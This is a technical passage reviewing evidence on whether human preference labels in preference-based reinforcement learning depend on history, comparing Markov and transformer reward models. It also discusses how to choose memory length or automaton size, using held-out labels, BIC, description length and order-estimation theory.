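In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) trained a new Markov baseline on the same human labels for locomotion and the robot arm. Its network was the same size as the original, two layers of 256 units. They tuned its training carefully and fed it random pieces of each clip, for example 64 of the 100 steps, with the label of the whole clip. Over five runs, it averaged 88 on locomotion and 80 on the robot arm, compared with the 84 and 75 that Kim and colleagues reported for Preference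 Transformer. It scored higher on five of the eight datasets.

This removes the main evidence for memory on those tasks, but it doesn't show that memory is harmful. Hejna and Sadigh copied Preference Transformer's scores from the original paper, so only the Markov model got the extra tuning. The result on the partly trained Hopper was also unstable, with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 35.

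Markov baselines may be weak partly because the additive constant in the learned reward is free. If the constant makes rewards negative, a robot can gain by falling early and ending the episode. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that performance dropped severely on some locomotion tasks when the Markov network had no final activation to limit its output range. For Hopper and Walker2d, whose episodes can end early, the researchers used an activation that rules out negative rewards. Kim and colleagues' original baseline had no output activation, although they rescaled the learned rewards before training agents.

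Hejna and Sadigh left out AntMaze, where the original margin was largest. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) covered it with new labels from about 100 paid workers who had no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. Workers saw instructions and five example answers, and the researchers discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on queries experts had also labeled. They then trained agents with three offline algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC), using three random seeds for each. The table gives the lead of a transformer similar to Preference Transformer over a Markov network, with the lead on scripted labels in brackets.

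| Task | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | −4 (−4) | +6 (+1) | +20 (−11) |
| AntMaze | 0 (−1) | +13 (+16) | +2 (−7) |
| Adroit (a robot hand) | +5 (+2) | +2 (−1) | +4 (+3) |

With IQL, the algorithm from the original study, the transformer's lead on AntMaze disappears. On the four mazes that both studies used, the transformer's average barely changes, from 49 to 51, while the Markov network's rises from 20 to 52. The Markov average also rises with scripted labels, from 26 to 58. Scripted labels involve no human judgement in either study, so the original baseline was probably weak for other reasons, such as training details or the number of labels.

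Yuan and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more stable and better on average, especially when rewards are sparse, and suggest that it captures key events as people do. The averages give this some support. Over all nine combinations, the transformer leads by 5 points with crowd labels and not at all with scripted ones. But TD3BC on locomotion accounts for most of the difference between label types, and without it the transformer leads by 3 points with crowd labels and 1 point with scripted ones. The learning algorithm seems to be part of the problem there, since on one Walker2d dataset the Markov reward fitted to crowd labels led to a score of 78 with IQL but only 26 with TD3BC. On AntMaze with CQL, the transformer's lead is larger with scripted labels than with human ones, so the way people judge key events can't be the main explanation.

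A single comparison on the partly trained Hopper is weak evidence, because scores vary widely between studies. With IQL and human labels, the Markov reward scored 12, 70 and 87 in the three studies. The transformer scored 85 for Kim and colleagues and 23 for Yuan and colleagues.

Researchers still start from different assumptions. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes human preferences as often non-Markovian, but its model also allows for disagreement between label sources, and pooling labels from such sources can look like history dependence. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* uses a Markov network and calls it the standard architecture. Some later comparisons also reuse earlier data. *PrefMMT* (2024) used the labels of Kim and colleagues for AntMaze and locomotion, so its results on those tasks are not independent evidence about people. It collected new labels only for robot manipulation.

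### Why attention weights are weak evidence

Kim and colleagues plotted the importance weights for a successful and a failed clip from AntMaze. The weights spiked at critical events, such as the turn towards the goal and the moment the robot flipped over. This shows that the model gave some steps more weight than others, but a Markov reward can also give a large value to a turn or a flip. The plots would be evidence of history dependence if they showed the same step counting differently after a different past.

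The labels don't determine the weights either. The model's utility for a clip is Σ wₜrₜ, where the weights wₜ add up to 1. In a two-step clip, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with rewards of 2 and 0 give a utility of 1. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 with rewards of 10 and 0 give the same utility, even though the step with the larger weight contributes nothing. It would be useful to train the same network on Markov labels and compare whether its weights spike at the same events.

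### Further checks on a fitted memory

Other checks can test directly whether a fitted memory reflects the labels. The ones described here are proposals, not published results.

**Held-out labels.** A designer can compare how well the memory model and the Markov model predict labels they didn't train on. The test clips should come from separate recordings, since otherwise a network may recognise footage it has seen, and from separate labelers if the claim is about people in general. If only the memory model is right on 10% of the labels and only the Markov model is right on 5%, detecting that difference 80% of the time takes about 470 test labels. Several datasets in these studies have fewer labels than that in total.

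**Shuffled steps.** The designer retrains the memory model with the steps of every clip in random order. Retraining is necessary because a network trained on ordered clips may fail on shuffled ones only because they are unfamiliar. If the retrained model predicts new labels equally well, the order added nothing. The test would detect the need to fetch the key before trying the door, but not the two-step preference for change, because swapping the steps turns *ab* into *ba*, which the labeler likes equally. It can also give a false positive if the reward is Markov but stage-dependent.

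**A shorter past.** One test is to let the reward at each step depend on only the last *k* steps, and to increase *k* from 1. If predictions stop improving at *k* = 2 or 3, the model may only be recovering a speed that the state omits. An improvement that appears only at *k* = 20 suggests a longer dependence. In a loosely related experiment, Hejna and Sadigh trained their own method on cropped clips from four datasets with human labels, and every score rose by 1 to 4 points. If the labels had depended mainly on events far apart in the clip, cropping should have lowered the scores, though it also provides extra training data, which could have hidden the drop.

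**Agreement between halves.** The designer fits one model to each half of the labels and computes both models' interaction contrasts on the same matched sets. Real contrasts should recur across the two fits, unlike those that come from label noise. If the true contrasts have variance *V* and each half adds independent noise with variance *N*, the correlation between the two sets of estimates is V/(V + N). Some artefacts also recur, such as those from a wrong link function or a network's bias towards recent steps. Repeating the procedure on labels generated from the fitted Markov reward shows how much agreement the network produces by itself.

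These checks take little compute compared with training agents. Kim and colleagues fit Preference Transformer to 1,000 labels in under ten minutes, so a hundred refits on generated labels would take less than 17 hours on one graphics card.

### What the evidence supports, task by task

In Key, Charger and the adapted moon landing, the labels depend on history by design, and recurrent networks can learn that dependence from scores for whole episodes. These results don't show that human labels also depend on history.

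On AntMaze, a model with memory sometimes produces a better agent, but this depends on the baseline and the learning algorithm, and it also happens when the labels are Markov. There is no good evidence yet that the human labels depend on history or that they are Markov, because the agents' scores would be nearly the same either way.

Hopper's scores vary too much between studies to support a conclusion. Walker2d is more informative because Kim and colleagues told labelers to mark down a robot that walked on one leg, which seems hard to judge from a single moment. Yet the Markov reward did about as well as Preference Transformer. Few clips may have shown this gait, or the joint angles at a single step may have been enough to detect it.

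On the robot arm, the original lead was only 2 points, and after tuning, the Markov baseline led by more than that. On Adroit, the transformer led by 5 points with IQL and crowd labels, but about four-fifths of that lead came from one dataset of expert hammering, where it scored 127 and the Markov network scored 91. With scripted labels, both scored 127. The Markov network did worse with crowd labels, but three seeds on one dataset can't show whether the cause was history dependence, noise or chance.

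The double backflip is the most promising case with human labels. Kim and colleagues gave 300 labels while training Hopper to rotate twice in each jump. An agent trained with Preference Transformer learned the double backflip, and one trained with a Markov reward did not. The researchers chose the task because counting rotations plausibly requires memory. But this was a demonstration on a single task, and the Hopper results above show how much tuning can improve a Markov baseline. Comparing against a tuned baseline and testing on labels generated from a Markov reward would show whether the fitted model uses its memory to count rotations.

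## How should memory length and automaton size be chosen?

A reward model with too little memory misses real dependences on history, and one with too much fits the noise in the labels. The designer can let the reward depend on the last *m* steps or add memory states to an automaton. The same rule may require a very small model of one kind but a very large model of the other.

### Windows and automata

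In a window model, each step's reward depends on that step and the *m* steps before it. With *N* state-action pairs, the full reward table has N^(m+1) entries. An automaton with *k* memory states has kN rewards and a table for updating the memory state.

Suppose turning the door handle earns a reward of 1 if the person has ever picked up the key. An automaton needs two memory states for this rule, however long ago the pickup happened, so with 40 state-action pairs it has 80 rewards. A window has to reach back to the pickup. If the person can pick up the key at the first of ten steps and turn the handle at the last, the window must cover all ten steps, and its reward table has 40^10 entries, one for every possible trajectory.

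If episodes can be arbitrarily long, some rules cannot be captured by a window of any fixed length. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) describes the Even Process, a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s come in blocks of even length. A model with two hidden states can reproduce it by tracking whether the current block's length so far is even or odd, but no finite Markov chain can. *Many Roads to Synchrony* (2010) defines the Markov order of a process as the number of past observations needed to predict as well as the entire past, and notes that it can be infinite for a hidden Markov model. Similarly, two memory states are enough to represent the labeler who prefers an odd number of *b*s, but no window shorter than the whole past is enough.

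Other rules need few parameters in a window model but many states in an automaton. Suppose a labeler gives a bonus whenever an action repeats the one from three steps earlier. A window model with a term for that match needs one extra parameter. An automaton has to store the last three actions, because each will be compared with a later one, and with four possible actions that takes 4^3 = 64 memory states.

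*The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) tested a compromise for an agent's own memory. In one task, the agent must press a button to switch off an invisible downward force before it can reliably reach a cookie. One bit is enough to remember whether the force is on, but two standard learning algorithms failed to make consistent use of a bit that the agent could set freely, partly because the agent could record that the force was off without having pressed the button. The agent learned better when it had a buffer and chose at each step whether to store the current observation. Unlike a window, such a buffer can hold an event from any number of steps back, but it can hold only events that really happened. A reward model could use the same kind of buffer.

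### Held-out labels

The most direct way to choose a size is to fit every candidate to some of the labels and compare their average log loss on the rest. The designer then picks the candidate with the lowest loss, or the smallest candidate whose loss is within a standard error of the lowest. The chosen candidate's measured loss is slightly too low because it was selected from several noisy estimates, so an unbiased estimate requires labels that weren't used for fitting or comparison.

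Splitting the pairs at random leaks information from the training set into the test set. Suppose 1,000 labels compare pairs drawn from 100 trajectories, so that each trajectory appears in 20 pairs. If the designer holds out a fifth of the pairs, each trajectory in the test set also appears in about 16 training pairs. A model with enough memory to distinguish every trajectory can learn a separate utility for each one. It then predicts the test labels well even though it has learned nothing about new trajectories, so comparing memory lengths by test accuracy favours the longest.

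To prevent this, the designer can split the trajectories into training and test sets and use only pairs whose two trajectories are in the same set. With 80% of the trajectories in the training set, about 640 of the 1,000 pairs can be used for training and 40 for testing. The other 320 have one trajectory in each set and are discarded. Suppose memory lowers the loss by 0.05 nats per label, the gap between the two preference models in the delivery study. (A nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) With 40 test labels, the standard error of that difference is also about 0.05. Using each fifth of the trajectories as the test set in turn gives about 200 test labels and a standard error of about 0.02.

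Even when the data are split by trajectory, differences between labelers can make memory look useful. Suppose one labeler likes fast movement and another likes slow movement, both have Markov rewards, and each labels recordings from a different starting room. A model with memory can store the starting room and apply that labeler's preference for the rest of the episode. It will predict labels on new trajectories from both rooms better than any single Markov reward, even though neither labeler cares about the past. Holding out all the answers of some labelers exposes the problem, provided that the remaining labelers saw recordings from both rooms.

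### The Bayesian information criterion

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses all the labels for fitting and subtracts a penalty for size. For a model with *d* parameters, *n* labels and maximum likelihood L, the score is

log L − (d/2) log n,

and the designer picks the model with the highest score. (Many texts multiply this by −2 and pick the lowest.)

The penalty comes from averaging the likelihood over a prior instead of taking its maximum. With *n* labels, the data determine each parameter to within about 1/√n, so only about that fraction of the parameter's prior range fits well. For *d* parameters the fraction is about n^(−d/2), and its logarithm is the penalty.

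With 1,000 labels, each parameter adds ½ ln 1,000, or about 3.45 nats, to the penalty. The table shows the penalties for enlarging a stationary Markov reward on 40 state-action pairs. The structure column, which BIC leaves out, is the penalty for specifying the update table.

| Addition | Extra rewards | Nats for rewards | Nats for structure | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table over the previous and current pair | 1,560 | 5,390 | 0 | 5,390 |
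| The same, with deterministic transitions | 120 | 414 | 0 | 410 |
| A second memory state | 40 | 138 | 55 | 190 |
| A second and a third memory state | 80 | 276 | 132 | 410 |

A model that gives every answer a probability of one half has a log-likelihood of −1,000 ln 2, or about −693. Perfect prediction would raise this to 0, so no model can improve on it by more than 693 nats. The full table's penalty is almost eight times that. The table also fails under the Akaike information criterion, which subtracts only 1 nat per parameter, because its penalty is still 1,560 nats.

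BIC may be too strict here, because most labels provide no information about any one entry of the table. A pair of ten-step trajectories contains 18 transitions, so 1,000 labels cover each of the 1,600 combinations about 11 times on average. Replacing *n* by 11 lowers the penalty to about 1,900 nats, which is still far too large. Deterministic transitions lower the penalty more, because each state-action pair then leads to a single next state. Only four pairs can follow it, which leaves 160 combinations.

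The data could justify a second memory state if adding it improves the fit by more than 0.19 nats per label. Suppose that a Markov reward predicts no better than chance on the chosen queries, while under the correct automaton the two trajectories in each query differ in utility by 2, so that labelers pick the better one 88% of the time. The automaton then improves the fit by about 330 nats in total, which is enough. With a utility gap of 1, the improvement is 110 nats, which is too little. If memory improves the fit by only 0.05 nats per label, it takes about 4,500 labels to justify a second state and about 190,000 to justify the full table.

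### Description length and priors over automata

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest message for sending the 1,000 answers to someone who already has the trajectories. The message contains a description of the reward model, followed by the answers, coded so that an answer with predicted probability *p* takes log₂(1/p) bits. Without a model, the answers take 1,000 bits. Describing one reward to a precision of about 1/√n takes ½ log₂ n bits, about 5 here, so the penalty for the rewards is the same as in BIC.

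The message must also describe the update table. With two memory states, the table has 80 entries of one bit each, for a total of 80 bits, or the 55 nats in the structure column.

Simple rules can have shorter descriptions than a full table. Suppose the code includes sentences of the form "once *x* has happened, the reward for *y* changes by *z*", where *x* and *y* are state-action pairs. Naming *x* and *y* takes 3.7 nats each and the size of the change takes 3.45, so the key rule takes about 11 nats instead of 190. If each label on a suitable query gains 0.11 nats, about 90 labels are enough to justify the rule. The designer must fix the code before looking at the labels, because otherwise they could give any rule a short description after seeing them.

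A Bayesian prior over automata expresses the same trade-off, because a prior probability of *P* corresponds to a description of length log(1/P). If all 2^80 update tables are equally probable, the penalty for each is 55 nats. But the Bayesian calculation adds up the evidence for all tables instead of picking one. If the trajectories never reach 30 of the 80 entries, 2^30 tables make identical predictions, with a combined prior probability of 2^(−50). The penalty then falls to 35 nats, because entries that the data cannot determine do not add to it.

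However many labels there are, the prior still determines the choice between automata that predict the same answers to every query in the data. Murjani and Patel cite several existing priors over automata but note that these describe sequences without actions or a policy, so a designer would have to adapt them.

*Hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (2024) treats the number of states as random and discourages needless splitting with a repulsive prior, which makes states with similar parameters unlikely. On tracking data from muskoxen, the method produced states that were more distinct. The same prior could harm a reward model, because states such as "has the key" and "doesn't have the key" may differ in only one of 40 rewards, and a prior based on overall similarity would tend to merge them.

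### Why surplus memory states break the standard theory

If the labeler's reward is Markov, the labels can't determine the update table of an automaton with two memory states. If the automaton never enters the second state, they can't determine the rewards there either. The likelihood therefore has long flat regions instead of the single peak assumed in the usual theory, so the chi-squared limit fails for the likelihood-ratio test.

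The chi-squared limit still holds for an update table fixed in advance, since only the rewards vary. But the fitting procedure picks whichever table fits best, so the statistic is the largest of many chi-squared variables.

With 40 choices each for *x* and *y*, there are 1,600 one-sentence rules. If the labeler's reward is Markov, twice the log-likelihood gain from any given rule exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. If the 1,600 statistics were independent, the largest would typically be about 12, and the correct 5% cutoff for the largest would be about 17. Many of the rules overlap, which lowers both numbers somewhat.

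The derivation of BIC fails for the same reason, because it assumes a single peak whose width shrinks as 1/√n in every direction. If the designer counted only the one extra reward, BIC would accept any rule whose statistic exceeded 6.9, and the best of 1,600 independent rules would almost always exceed that. Adding the 7.4 nats for naming *x* and *y* raises the threshold to 21.7, which cuts the false-alarm rate to about 0.5%.

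### What order estimation shows

Statisticians have studied the same problem under the name "order estimation". The order is the window length of a Markov chain or the number of hidden states in a hidden Markov model. An estimator is consistent if it finds the correct order with enough data.

For Markov chains, Csiszár and Shields proved that BIC is consistent even without an upper limit on the order. In *Consistent order estimation and minimal penalties*, Gassiat and van Handel (2010) proved the same for a class of mixture models with independent observations, and showed that penalties growing only as log log *n* can be enough. They noted that it was still unknown whether BIC is consistent for hidden Markov models, even with a limit on the number of states.

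The number of states is harder to choose in hidden Markov models because the likelihood gain from an unneeded state can keep growing with the data. Gassiat and Rousseau (2012), in *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models*, explain that the likelihood-ratio statistic is unbounded even when comparing one hidden state with two. Heavier penalties than BIC's restore consistency, as does a prior that gives low enough probability to chains that hardly ever switch state. With two hidden states and one parameter for each state's observations, Gassiat and Rousseau's condition on the prior requires the Dirichlet weights for each row of transition probabilities to sum to more than 4. A uniform prior's weights sum to 2, so it does not meet the condition.

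*Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2018) derives the correct distribution of the statistic for a related class of models and proves that simulating data from the smaller fitted model gives valid cutoffs. It also shows that such tests can be weak. When the observations are normally distributed, the smallest detectable difference between regimes can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/8), where n is the sample size, so halving it can take 256 times as much data, compared with four times in an ordinary test. *Are Information criteria good enough* (2023) proposes checking how well each number of regimes fits, and finds that for count data the regimes' means must be quite different before the test detects them, especially in small samples.

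None of these theorems covers comparisons of trajectories, but part of the argument carries over. With fixed-length episodes and finitely many states and actions, the number of trajectories is finite. No reward model can fit better than an arbitrary utility over those trajectories, which has a fixed number of parameters, so the spurious gain in fit from surplus memory states stays bounded as labels accumulate. BIC's penalty keeps growing and eventually rules those states out. With 10^16 trajectories, this may take far more labels than any real dataset contains, which is why the structure term matters.

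This assumes that the link function is correct. If it is wrong, the misfit grows in proportion to the number of labels, and adding any memory state that reduces it will eventually improve the BIC score. More labels then lead to a larger automaton, even if the labeler's reward is Markov.

If the memory changes at random and restarts for each answer, the answers are independent, so results for mixtures are more relevant than results for one long hidden Markov sequence.

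One method from this literature has a useful counterpart. Lehéricy (2016), in *Consistent order estimation for nonparametric Hidden Markov Models*, estimates the number of hidden states from the rank of a matrix built from two consecutive observations. For comparisons, the designer can choose a reference beginning h₀ and a reference ending w₀, and fill a matrix with the interaction contrasts

u(hw) − u(hw₀) − u(h₀w) + u(h₀w₀),

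with a row for each beginning *h* and a column for each ending *w*. All the beginnings must have the same length and end in the same environment state. Beginnings that can share a memory state have identical rows, and the row for h₀ is zero, so *k* memory states give a rank of at most *k* − 1. An estimated rank of 2 therefore means at least three memory states. The true number can be higher. In a charging task where the final reward is proportional to a charge of 0, 1 or 2, the rows are multiples of one another and the rank is only 1.

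### Finding the automaton

After choosing the number of memory states, one still has to find the automaton. Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-hard to find the smallest automaton that accepts every string on one list and rejects every string on another. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a list of comparisons is at least as hard when a sequence's value is the output of the automaton's final state and the only outputs are 0 and 1. A strict preference then means that the preferred sequence has value 1 and the other has value 0, so comparisons can encode Gold's two lists. This argument doesn't cover automata that add up rewards along the way, though nothing suggests that they are easier to find.

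This problem is less severe for a learner that can choose its queries. REMAP, from *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, starts with one state and adds another only when the answers require it, so its automaton is always as small as any that fits the answers so far. With noisy labels, however, a method that must fit every answer keeps adding states to fit the wrong ones.

Other methods set the size by hand or put a limit on it. Early and colleagues gave their recurrent networks a memory of two real numbers because they knew two were enough for their tasks. Each number can take many values, so the networks can have far more than two memory states. Shehab and colleagues set an upper limit on the number of memory states.

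*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists several other approaches to learning reward machines, including local search, integer programming and classical automaton learning from a fixed set of recordings. It also mentions an earlier finding that the smallest reward machine isn't always best when the agent sees only part of its environment. A machine that is just large enough to compute the reward may discard facts that the agent needs to predict what happens next.

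*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that reward machines that agree on every sequence the environment can produce may differ on sequences it cannot produce. The designer can therefore choose a smaller machine, but should recheck it if a change in the environment makes some of those sequences possible.

Restricting the form of the memory makes the search much easier. Only 1,600 rules have the form "once *x* has happened, the reward for *y* changes", and fitting each one to 1,000 labels is an ordinary logistic regression with 41 parameters. A designer can try them all, keep the best if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 11 nats, and repeat. This search can miss events that matter only in combination. If a door opens when exactly one of two switches has been flipped, and each has been flipped independently half the time, neither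 switch alone predicts whether the door opens.
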